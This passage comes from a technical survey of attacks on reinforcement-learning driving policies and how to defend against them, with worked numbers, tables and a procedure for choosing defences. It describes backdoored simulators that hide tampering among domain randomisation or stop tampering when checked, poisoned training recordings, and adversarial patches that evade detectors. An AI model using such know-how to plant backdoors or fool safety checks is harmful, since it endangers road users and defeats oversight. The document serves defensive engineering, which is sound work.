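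Simulators that have not been tampered with also produce mismatches. In domain randomisation, developers deliberately add noise to images and disturb actions during training so that the policy can cope with the differences between simulation and reality. An attacker can hide the trigger and the random actions among these disturbances. Switching off the randomisation would make tampering easier to see, but an attacker could program the simulator to stop tampering whenever it was off. Rathbun and colleagues suggest searching for a statistical link between particular patterns in the image, particular actions and a loss of control, but they expect that it would be difficult to keep false alarms rare.

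### Checking code and data

For now, Rathbun and colleagues recommend reading the simulator's code, which means using an open-source simulator or writing one in-house. Their attack fits into a short piece of code between the agent's action and the physics calculation. A reviewer who checks every place where the program can alter, skip or replace an action has a good chance of finding it, unless the attacker has disguised it as domain randomisation. The developer should then build the simulator from the reviewed code, because otherwise the program that runs may contain code the reviewer never saw.

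Code review cannot find a backdoor in a learned simulator. In a video world model like the one in *BadDreamer*, the rule that yellow riders disappear is in the weights, not the code, so the developer has to examine the training data.

Data provenance means keeping a record of where each recording came from and who has changed it since. The developer can store a digital fingerprint of every file when the car uploads it, and check it whenever a contractor returns the file. A labelling company has good reason to add labels but none to alter the images or steering data. The check would expose a rider pasted into four frames or a left turn the car never made, but not a recording that a supplier fabricated before the developer first received it.

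The content of recordings from outside sources may reveal an attack. In every poisoned *BadDreamer* clip, a nearby rider disappears from one frame to the next. Object-tracking software could flag such clips for inspection, though Shuai and colleagues did not test this or any other defence.

Records of origin could also make voting defences more useful. COPA trains policies on separate groups of recordings and has them vote, which works only if the poison reaches few of the groups. If a supplier poisons 10% of the data and the developer distributes the recordings at random, every group will contain some poisoned recordings. If the developer instead puts each supplier's recordings in a separate group, a malicious supplier can corrupt only one vote. But each policy would then learn from only one supplier's roads and traffic, and would probably drive worse elsewhere.

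## How far the experiments apply to real vehicles

No published study appears to have attacked a full-size car driven by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The attacks and defences described so far ran in simulators or on small robots. Demontis and colleagues find that research on driving attacks relies mostly on simulators, probably because automated cars are expensive.

### What the experiments tested

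| Experiments | What the policy receives | What it controls | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attacks on left turns, and the defences against them | 26 numbers about the car and its neighbours | Acceleration | SUMO simulator |
| Motorway detector, observation cleaning | Positions and speeds of nearby vehicles | Choice of manoeuvre | highway-env simulator |
| Backdoor triggered by two passing cars | 259 numbers | Steering and speed | MetaDrive simulator |
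| Painted lines, steering interference | Camera images | Steering and speed | CARLA simulator |
| Roadside pattern | Grey image from above | Steering and speed | Racing game |
| Backdoors triggered by foam or a printed patch | Depth camera, or camera and lidar | Speed and turning | Simulators and small robots |

A policy that receives a list of vehicles has no perception stage to attack, so the experimenter writes false numbers directly into the list. On a real car, this would require access to the link between perception and planning. Buddareddygari and colleagues point out that such attacks assume full access to the agent's observations at all times. An attacker outside the car would have to find a physical change that makes the perception system produce the intended false numbers, and the experiments on left turns did not test this.

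A policy that controls only acceleration cannot leave its lane, but it also cannot steer around danger. In the simulation by Fan and colleagues, the car can brake or accelerate at up to 7.6 metres per second squared. That is plausible for hard braking on a dry road, but accelerating at this rate would take a car from rest to 100 kilometres per hour in 3.7 seconds, which few family cars can do. The simulated attacker can therefore push the car into a junction unusually fast, which probably inflates the collision rates.

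Reinforcement learning has controlled full-size cars in field tests, though neither of the two described here included an attack. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a two-seat electric car learned to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, with a safety driver who returned it to the centre of the lane after mistakes. According to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), Jang and colleagues ran learned controllers on 100 vehicles on a motorway in Nashville in November 2022 to smooth the traffic. The backdoored controller in *Stop-and-Go* had a similar purpose, so that attack may be the one whose target most resembles a system that has driven on public roads.

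A more recent road test gives some idea of how well simulator results carry over to real vehicles. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) compares two versions of a driving policy on a full-scale vehicle, one trained by imitation and the other fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised the simulator score from 0.861 to 0.904. On a 144-metre route, the fine-tuned version drove an average of 51.6 metres before a human had to intervene, compared with 41.2 metres for the other version. It got further in all six pairs of runs, which would have a 1-in-64 chance of happening if the two were equally good.

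The ranking from simulation held on the real vehicle, but a policy that scored 0.9 in simulation completed only about a third of the route. Neither version had trained on data from this vehicle, which partly explains the poor driving. Attack results might carry over in the same way, so simulation may correctly show which of two attacks is more dangerous but be badly wrong about how often either would cause a crash. The same paired design would suit a first attack test on a closed track, with each drive run both with and without the attack.

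### What ε means in metres and pixels

Most papers state the perturbation budget on rescaled inputs, so a reader has to know the scale to judge the attack. If a simulator divides each value by a fixed range, then

$$\text{physical error} = \varepsilon \times \text{range}$$

In a Farama Foundation example for highway-env, the range is 100 metres for positions and 20 metres per second for speeds. A budget of ε = 0.05 then allows errors of 5 metres and 1 metre per second. An error of 5 metres can shift a vehicle's observed position by roughly a car's length along the road, or sideways into the next lane, since it is more than a lane's width. The list also contains a "presence" value of 1 for each vehicle that is there. Lowering this to 0.95 is within the budget but has no physical meaning.

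Experimenters can choose their own ranges, as the Farama Foundation's code shows. Doubling the range to 200 metres would double the permitted position error, so two papers with equal budgets may have tested attackers of very different strength. If a paper scales bearings of ±180 degrees to ±1, a budget of 0.05 allows an error of 9 degrees, which shifts the apparent position of a vehicle 40 metres away by more than 6 metres sideways.

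Limits on changes to images can be similarly confusing. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used a limit of ε = 1 to attack small robots that followed a track by camera. The robot's software had divided each colour value by a standard deviation of about 0.225, so ε = 1 corresponds to 0.225 of the full brightness range, or about 57 of 255 levels. This is only a quarter of the change that Buddareddygari and colleagues allowed for their roadside pattern, even though their stated limit was 0.9.

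After the conversion, a designer can compare the budget with ordinary sensor errors. Automotive radar normally measures distance to well within a metre, so an error of 5 metres would require deliberate interference or a serious fault.

### What an attack needs on the road

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much computing time live attacks need on the robot's own computer, which had 33 milliseconds to process each image. Running ten-step PGD on every third frame increased the processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, a drop that a simple monitor could detect. The steering network was trained on labelled images, not by reinforcement learning, but the attack's computing time depends on the network's size rather than its training method. A policy that receives a short list of numbers is much smaller, so computing time is mainly an obstacle for attacks on images.

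In the same experiments, Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software. Such an attacker could also overwrite the network's output before it reached the motors. Doing so changed the steering by 0.72 on average, compared with 0.42 for PGD, and added only 2.1% to the processing time. An attacker with this much access therefore has little reason to calculate subtle perturbations, except to evade a safety layer that checks the steering commands.

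Physical attacks require neither the break-in nor the calculation. When the team projected false lane lines onto the track, the steering changed by 0.27, with no extra computation on the robot. But the attacker has to allow for light, weather and viewing angle. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a patch on a simulated road stopped one driving agent only after they corrected the patch's colours for the way the simulator displayed them. They had also switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch. Real sunlight, shadows and rain would be harder to allow for.

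Bad conditions such as fog or glare can also help the attacker. They make the car's perception less certain, so a smaller disturbance may be enough to change its decision. Demontis and colleagues note that most studies leave out weather, sensor noise, calibration errors and delays, so it is unknown whether those studies overstate or understate how well attacks would work on real vehicles.

Many of the experiments also omit sensor fusion, in which a car combines several kinds of sensor. Wong and colleagues, for example, attacked only agents without lidar and left fusion to future work. However, the camera-blur tests showed that a second sensor does not guarantee protection.

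### When the rest of the system overrules the network

A learned network is only one part of a driving system, so an error in it may not affect how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of this. The researchers printed stop signs with adversarial patterns from earlier research and filmed them from different distances. The best attack hid the sign from an object detector 71.2% of the time. They then used the measured detection rates in a simulation of a car with object tracking, planning and control. The simulated car stopped properly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

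A detector under attack can still find a sign in time for the car to stop. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one attacked detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. The car covers those 5 metres in 0.37 seconds, or about seven frames at 20 frames per second. If each frame is independent, the chance of missing the sign in all seven is less than one in ten million. The tracker also retains a sign once the detector has found it.

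However, the simulation dropped detections at random. A real pattern that fools the detector in one frame will often fool it in the next, so the result may understate the danger. An attacker can also adapt. When Wang and colleagues designed the patterns with the braking distance and the rest of the system in mind, the violation rate rose by around 70%. The detectors were not trained by reinforcement learning, but a false observation could be filtered in the same way before it reaches a learned planner.

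Wong and colleagues found a similar effect after the planning stage. They attacked three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for simulated driving. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer two of them off course changed the direction that the network proposed, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both agents had a rule that discarded the network's path if it pointed too far from the next GPS target. When the team switched off this rule, the attack succeeded on one agent, TCP, but the steering controller still blocked it on the other, NEAT.

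Such rules make some attacks harder without making the policy itself more robust. The attacker in these tests could not alter GPS readings, and one who could might be able to use the rules against the car. It also remained easy to make the car stop, probably because the rules checked its direction and a halt did not violate them. A designer who tests attacks on the learned policy without the rules may therefore overestimate the danger from false steering, but the risk of a car stopping in a busy lane remains.

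### Measures for a fair comparison

Papers should report how often a car completes its task as well as how often it crashes, because a car can avoid causing collisions by never moving. In the tests by Fan and colleagues with ε = 0.03, the TD3 agent crashed in 45% of runs, compared with 97% for PPO. But the TD3 agent completed the turn in only 3% of runs, so about half of its runs ended in neither a crash nor a success.

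Wei and colleagues tested each trained agent 500 times. An agent that never crashed in those runs could still have a true crash rate of 0.6%, or one crash in every 167 turns, which would be intolerable on a road. Training the same method again can also produce an agent that performs very differently. At ε = 0.05, DARRL completed 42% of turns on average, with a spread of 24 percentage points between training runs, while the spread for the CARRL method of Wei and colleagues was only 0.3 points.

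Time to collision detects near misses. It is the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes its speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

In the earlier braking example, the car should have braked at 40 metres while closing at 9 metres per second, 4.4 seconds before a collision. The attack delayed braking until 36.4 metres, which left 4.0 seconds. This delay would show up in the lowest time to collision in each run, but not in the collision rate. Time to collision does not cover a car that drifts onto the wrong side of an empty road, so a fair test also has to count traffic violations.

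Researchers should report each measure both with and without an attack. The tests under attack should include adaptive attackers, which are trained against the finished defence. These attackers should have the same access and the same physical budget for every method compared. Wong and colleagues propose a public leaderboard where some teams submit attacks and others submit driving agents. This would help with adaptive testing because teams would keep submitting new attacks after a defence was published.

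A fall in reward is a poor substitute for these measures, so the attackers in the left-turn studies aimed for collisions instead. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, PPO drove faster under the ε = 0.03 attack, at 13.40 metres per second instead of 12.97, but crashed in 82% of runs. The reward per step is the speed divided by 15, minus 1 point for a collision, so driving faster earns more at each step without a collision.

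| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Normal turn | 20 × 0.865 | 17.3 |
| Attacked car crashes at step 18 | 18 × 0.893 − 1 | 15.1 |
| Attacked car drives at half speed, no crash | 30 × 0.432 | 13.0 |

The slow drive has a lower return than the crash. A larger crash penalty would reverse the order, but the comparison would then depend on whatever penalty the developer chose.

### What the rules require

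Many countries legally require carmakers to manage cybersecurity, but their laws rarely mention attacks on learned policies. UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run an approved cybersecurity management system and identify and treat the risks to each type of vehicle, including risks from suppliers. The European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024, while the United States does not use it. The regulation's list of threats includes tampering with what a sensor measures and one vehicle posing as many, the method the colluding cars used against traffic signals. The list does not include poisoned training data or adversarial inputs, but a manufacturer that buys recorded driving would still need to consider poisoning in a thorough assessment of its suppliers.

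ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, describes how to carry out such an assessment, and carmakers commonly use it to support approval under Regulation 155. It sets out a process but does not prescribe any particular defence or mention either kind of attack. One of its methods rates an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment it requires. Most of the experiments measure only the damage an attack does, so an engineer would have to estimate these five factors separately.

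Two other ISO documents concern safety. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers undesired safety-related behaviour in road vehicles that use AI, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems, including cybersecurity. Neither document's stated scope mentions poisoning or adversarial inputs.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. But as adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply this article directly to vehicles that need type approval, the official clearance a vehicle model needs before sale. It requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing new vehicle rules for AI safety components. Any legal duty for carmakers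 to protect against these particular attacks would have to come from those vehicle rules.

The draft European standard *prEN 18282* covers technical measures against the same attacks on high-risk AI systems. Carmakers could follow it voluntarily, but they would still have to decide how to apply it to driving, including how many metres of error a policy should withstand and how to check recordings from a supplier.

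## Choosing a defence for a given threat

Standards leave the choice of defence to the carmaker. Most research surveys describe attacks well but give carmakers little help in matching a defence to a particular car.

### What earlier surveys leave out

*The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early review of the field, distinguishes safety research, which tries to stop an agent from learning dangerous behaviour, from security research, which deals with people who deliberately provoke it. The distinction still matters when choosing a defence, because a safety proof does not replace a defence against attack. A car with a provably safe policy can still crash if someone falsifies its observations.

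The table shows how Demontis and colleagues rate this survey and seven others on five points. It includes *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning*, by Lei, Ye and colleagues, which sorts attacks and defences by the part of the decision problem they concern. It also includes surveys by the teams of Chen, Shen, Ibrahum, Badjie, Standen and Mo.

| Survey | Recent literature | Defences | Specific to reinforcement learning | Single- and multi-agent | Guidance on choice |
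|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir, 2018 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chen, 2019 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shen, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lei and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ibrahum, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Badjie, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mo, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standen, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

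Three of the eight surveys offer guidance, but Chen's is old, Badjie's is about image classifiers, and Standen's covers only multi-agent systems. The surveys by Lei's and Mo's teams are rated as lacking only guidance, though this is debatable for Lei's, which compares the advantages and disadvantages of the main methods. The ratings table also credits Shen's survey with covering defences, while the accompanying text describes it as covering attacks but not defences.

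Newer surveys fill some of the gaps. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, cover false observations and changes to the environment's dynamics, with adversarial training as the main remedy. They recommend safety shields and constraints for dangers that a developer can measure and specify in advance. They also note that policies with memory tend to withstand a single false observation better, because each decision draws on several observations, and warn that distillation still leaves a network open to effective attacks. The survey does not cover falsified rewards or backdoors, so a developer who buys training data needs guidance from another source.

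Wu and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that they knew of no comprehensive review of attacks and adversarial training for deep reinforcement learning, although Schott's team had published one the year before. Wu's survey groups defences by technique, such as detection or distillation, so a designer who starts from a threat has to read through every technique to find the relevant ones.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) records which component each attack targets, what failure results and how the error spreads through the car. Tracing that spread is useful because the rest of the car can cancel an error, as the stop-sign experiments showed. However, the taxonomy covers deep learning in general, not reinforcement learning specifically.

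### Checking the newest survey

Demontis and colleagues aimed to provide the missing guidance, and their table of defences is the best starting point available. A designer can search it by learning method, what the attacker changes and the attacker's goal. For a single agent that learns off-policy and faces false observations after training, the search returns eleven defences. But it leaves out Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes of action, one of the best-known defences against false observations, because the table lists it under changes to the environment.

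The survey also undercounts the defences tested on driving. One passage mentions a single such defence, and a later one mentions two, *CROP* on a straight road and the cooperative training of Wang, Wang and Aouf at a junction. The survey's own table lists at least three more: DARRL, the CAMP method of Wang and colleagues, and a method by Wang and Aouf (2024) that combines adversarial training with detection. The reference list of *Less is More*, by Fan and colleagues, includes further work on slip roads, lane changes and vehicle control. The survey's table also lists the cooperative method twice, once as off-policy and once as on-policy, so a designer cannot tell from it which kind of learner the method suits.

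Defences against availability attacks exist, but few have been tested on a driving task. Nine entries in the survey's table have goals that the survey classes as availability violations, and four of those concern poisoning. The survey's discussion of future research nevertheless says that availability attacks "remain undefended". Its example is adversarial policies, which the survey classes elsewhere as integrity violations.

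The advice on computing time also needs care. Demontis and colleagues list the frame-prediction detector of Lin and colleagues among defences that add no overhead, although it must predict a frame at every step while the agent acts. They prefer defences applied during training and count *CROP* among them, but its certificates apply only to a smoothed policy, which took seconds per decision in the video-game tests.

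Finally, a matching entry in the table means that someone has tried a defence, but it may not have worked. For example, the table has one entry for removing a planted backdoor from a trained policy, but later in the survey Demontis and colleagues write that integrity violations lack effective solutions because fine-tuning on clean data has proved insufficient.

### The evidence for each kind of attack

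The next table adds the information a designer needs after finding a match. "Adaptive" means the attacker prepared the attack with the defence in mind.

| Attack | Defences tested | Best evidence | On driving | Against adaptive attacks | On hardware | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False observations | Robust training, certificates, detectors, cleaning | Wei and colleagues: 3.7% collisions at ε = 0.03, but 38.7% at 0.07 | Simulator | Detector, on video games | No | New attackers trained against the finished driver |
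| Patterns in the scene | Tracking, checks on the planned path | Checks blocked false steering but not false stops | Simulator | Stop signs only; violations rose | Filmed signs, simulated car | Training on varied road markings |
| Hostile road users | Retraining against them | Higher reward on a motorway | Simulator | Simulated robots; new opponents won | No | A way to separate faults from unavoidable crashes |
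| False messages | Cooperative robust training | One junction task | Simulator | Unclear | No | Tests with many cars and colluding senders |
| Steering interference | Action-robust training, progressive network | Better driving under a known attack | Simulator | No | No | Protection from unfamiliar attackers |
| False rewards | Noise correction, cautious policies | Guarantees under assumptions about the attacker | No | No | No | A driving test |
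| Poisoned recordings | Voting | Proof for a limited number of recordings | Simulator | Proof covers any edit | No | Protection from a supplier who poisons many |
| Altered training environment | None against a policy the attacker teaches | – | – | – | – | A defence |
| False updates in shared training | SecApp | Beat earlier defences across thirteen attacks | Simulator | Yes | No | Protection from a malicious majority |
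| Backdoors | Filters, trigger reconstruction, smoothing, retraining | Smoothing cut failures from 100% to 21% for one harmful action | Simulator | Two defences failed | Attacks on small robots | A defence for a malicious simulator |
| Stolen policy | None | – | – | – | – | A defence |

Protection against steering interference is weaker than the two defences in its row suggest. *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises another learned controller, built to keep a vehicle stable under attack, because its designers fitted it to one learned attacker. Nobody knows how well it would work against interference of a different frequency, strength or pattern. The progressive network has the same limitation.

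The table does not cover every backdoor defence. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes one that works on the outputs of units inside the network, and other teams have proposed PolicyCleanse, for agents that compete with each other, and SHINE. Attacks have also spread to other stages. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) concerns backdoors that enter through a single component or after training, both of which a developer would miss by screening only the training data.

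Demontis and colleagues know of no defence against policy theft. The privacy methods that Lei and colleagues review, such as encryption and differential privacy, mainly protect the data an agent uses. They would not stop a competitor from filming a robotaxi and training a network to imitate it.

### A procedure for choosing

A designer can use the table as follows.

1. List everyone who can affect the car or its training, including suppliers, other road users and anyone who can send it a message. For each, write down what they can change and what they might want.
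2. Convert each possible change, and the ε in any paper you rely on, into metres, degrees or numbers of recordings.
3. Remove access where that is cheaper than resisting the attack. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes a backdoor without a known countermeasure, advises developers to isolate their training systems so that attackers can hardly reach them.
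4. Find the attack in the table and discard defences that do not fit the car. CAMP and COPA, for instance, need a fixed list of actions. Demontis and colleagues add that a defence should use hardware already on board, since nobody is likely to fit a lidar to a camera-only car just for security.
5. Compare the published test with the attack from step 2. A test with errors of 5 metres does not support a defence against errors of 20 metres, or against an invented car.
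6. Install the defence in the complete driving system and train a new attacker against it. Measure collisions, unfinished journeys and false alarms, both with and without an attack.
7. Record what is still unprotected, and decide whether to restrict where the car drives, change supplier or accept the risk.

Step 3 comes before choosing a learned defence because removing an attacker's access works regardless of how the attacker would have used it. Step 7 is easy to skip, but each of the following three systems still has an important gap at the end.

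### A motorway planner that receives messages

Suppose a planner chooses lanes and speeds on a motorway. It has its own radar and receives other cars' positions by radio. An attacker with a valid transmitter could shift a car's reported position, invent a car or report that a lane is empty.

Robust training covers only the first of these. In the left-turn experiments, the attacker could change each input by at most 0.07. If the planner's input includes a "presence" value for each vehicle, as in the motorway simulator, inventing a car changes that value from 0 to 1. Pintor and colleagues tested their motorway detector against larger changes, but their attacks did not have to produce believable traffic. The detector might miss a false car that keeps to its lane at a normal speed.

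Checking messages against the radar is a better first defence. By the earlier safety-layer formula, a car at 30 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after 0.2 seconds needs 81 metres to stop. Radar reaches up to about 200 metres, so on a clear road the car does not need a message to avoid a stationary obstacle. The designer can therefore set two rules. No message can make the car ignore a vehicle that the radar detects, and a message alone can make the car slow gently but not brake hard.

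Digital certificates would keep out outsiders, but not an attacker who holds a valid one. Cooperative robust training is the closest match in the survey's table, but it was tested at a junction. Demontis and colleagues also point out that none of the multi-agent defences they reviewed is designed specifically for low overhead or efficient scaling to large groups.

The remaining risk is a false message about a place the radar cannot see, such as the road in front of a lorry. An attacker can slow the traffic if the planner trusts such messages, but a planner that ignores them all would miss genuine warnings of a crash ahead. Requiring confirmation from a second car would help against a lone attacker but not against two who cooperate.

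### A policy trained offline on externally labelled data

A carmaker might record its own driving, pay an outside firm to label the position of each object and the manoeuvre at each moment, and then use offline reinforcement learning to train a policy on the labelled data. The carmaker still has the original recordings, so it can check that the firm has not altered the images or steering data. False labels are harder to catch. If the carmaker calculates rewards from the labelled positions, a label that moves a pedestrian off the road removes the penalty for driving where the pedestrian actually was.

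Voting is the only defence in the table with a proof for this situation, and the strength of its guarantee depends on how recordings are assigned to groups. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) suggests assigning each recording according to its contents, so an edit may move a recording from one group to another and corrupt two policies. The paper therefore counts a replaced recording as two changes. When 30 policies vote for braking and 20 for keeping speed, the guarantee covers the addition of four false recordings but the replacement of only two. If the carmaker instead assigns recordings by a serial number fixed before they go to the labelling firm, each edited recording stays in its group and the vote withstands four edits.

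The vote is easiest to change when the policies disagree. Wu and colleagues call these moments bottleneck states, and make the decision more robust by adding up the votes from several recent steps. Suppose braking leads by 26 votes, then by 20, and now by 2. If only the latest votes counted, one corrupted policy could produce a tie. Over all three steps the lead is 48, and each corrupted policy can reduce it by at most 6 (2 per step), so seven corrupted policies could not change the decision.

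Old votes can also delay a necessary change. If all 50 policies voted to keep speed at the last two steps and all 50 now vote to brake because a child has run into the road, keeping speed still wins by 100 votes to 50. At five decisions a second, the car brakes 0.2 seconds late. Wu and colleagues also propose a version that chooses, at each moment, the number of steps that gives the largest average lead per step. Here the latest step alone gives a lead of 50 votes, two steps give a tie and three give an average lead of about 17, so this version would count only the latest step and the car would brake at once.

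Voting protects against a few false labels, while checking a random sample works best against many. Suppose a second firm independently labels 500 of 10,000 recordings and always notices a false label. The chances are then as follows.

| Poisoned recordings | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Vote with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | Safe |
| 20 | 64% | May fail |
| 100 | 99% | May fail |

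With 100 poisoned recordings spread at random over 50 groups, about 43 groups would contain at least one, far more than any vote could tolerate. But the sample would almost certainly reveal the poisoning.

Attacks between these extremes remain a risk. If an attacker falsifies 20 recordings of one rare situation, there is about a one-in-three chance that the sample misses them all, and the attacker may still win the vote. Checking a larger share of rare situations would reduce this risk, but the carmaker has to guess which ones matter. A better algorithm may not remove the risk, because Wu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that offline learning is strictly harder to protect from poisoning than learning by interaction.

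### A camera policy trained in an outside simulator

The third system turns camera images directly into steering and speed, and its developer trains it in a simulator from another company. Its two main threats are patterns in the scene after deployment and a backdoor planted through the simulator.

Robustness certificates are of little use against adversarial patterns. The certified radii are too small to cover most changes to a camera image, and many of the methods require a fixed list of actions. Training on varied road markings, lighting and objects is a reasonable precaution, but nobody has shown how much it helps a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. The developer would have to measure this by searching for new patterns that make the finished policy fail.

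To detect the backdoor attack of Rathbun and colleagues, the developer needs to compare the action that the policy requested with the movement that followed, and to read the code that connects the two. Comparing the simulator's physics with a real car would not reveal the attack, because the physics and lighting are the same as in the honest simulator. The program changes only which action it carries out, so every individual movement is realistic.

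Where the simulator runs also matters. Rathbun and colleagues name cloud computing providers as possible attackers, since they too could change what happens during training. A developer who reviews an open-source simulator and then runs it on a rented computer is still exposed to an attack by the provider. Isolating the training computer from the internet keeps intruders out, but it does not help if the malicious program is already on the computer.

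An independent safety layer is the best protection once the car is on the road, provided the car already has radar. The layer can brake if a painted pattern or a hidden trigger makes the policy drive towards another vehicle. It should receive the radar data directly, not through the policy's network, which may have learned to ignore that data.

The layer does not prevent harmful actions that keep the car far enough from everything radar detects. Radar does not detect painted lane lines or the colour of a traffic light. If a trigger made the car run a red light at an empty crossing, the layer would not activate until another vehicle arrived, and by then there might be no time to stop.

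### Combining defences

All three systems need several defences, but defences that work separately do not always work together. For example, two detectors might each catch 90% of false observations and raise false alarms on 0.1% of normal ones. If their errors are independent, responding when either detector raises an alarm catches 99% of false observations, with false alarms on about 0.2% of normal ones. Responding only when both do catches 81%, with false alarms on 0.0001%.

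| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms at 5 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either detector raises an alarm | 99% | 36 an hour |
| Act only if both do | 81% | One in 56 hours |

Neither result would hold in real traffic, because an unusual lorry may set off both detectors at once, and an attacker who knows about both can search for observations that evade them together. Two detectors with the same input are also likely to share weaknesses. Errors in a radar check and a camera check are more independent, so combining them protects better than running two sophisticated checks on the same image.

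Few driving experiments have combined defences. Mohan and colleagues averaged three cleaned observations and describe this as the first ensemble of defences for driving agents. It sharply reduced collisions, but the attack was not designed to account for the filters. Wang and Aouf had already combined adversarial training with detection in 2024. Their detector uses saliency, a measure of which sensor inputs most influenced the action. A person supervising the car could also see this information, but Demontis and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to manipulate the explanation as well as the action.

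Mohan and colleagues plan to combine their filters with robust training, but two of the filters learned what normal traffic looks like from the ordinary policy's drives (the autoencoder from 5,000 observations). A robust policy may drive more slowly, as Wei and colleagues' did, and keep different distances. The filters could then treat its normal observations as noise and alter them. The developer would have to retrain the filters on the robust policy's drives, then check that the policy still drives well with filtered observations.

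A filter can also weaken a certificate. Suppose a policy is certified to keep the same action for any change to its input shorter than 0.04, and a filter in front of the policy can double the length of some changes. An attacker then needs a change of only 0.02 at the filter's input to reach the limit. A filter that never lengthens a change preserves the certificate, but an autoencoder is not guaranteed to have this property unless its developer proves it.

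Some combinations leave the original vulnerability in place. Robust training with a budget of 0.05 does not remove a backdoor that responds to a much larger trigger. Robust training can also make a policy correct its course too weakly after someone interferes with the steering. Every learned filter or detector is another component in which a supplier could hide a backdoor.

The safest combinations of defences act at different stages: checks on suppliers before training, robust training, and a safety layer with its own sensor after deployment. Even these can share a weakness, for example if the same company supplies the simulator and the data used to test the safety layer. A developer can find out what each defence contributes by switching it off and training a new attacker against the rest. If the results stay the same without it, it may be better to leave it out, since it uses computing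 time and may cause false alarms.
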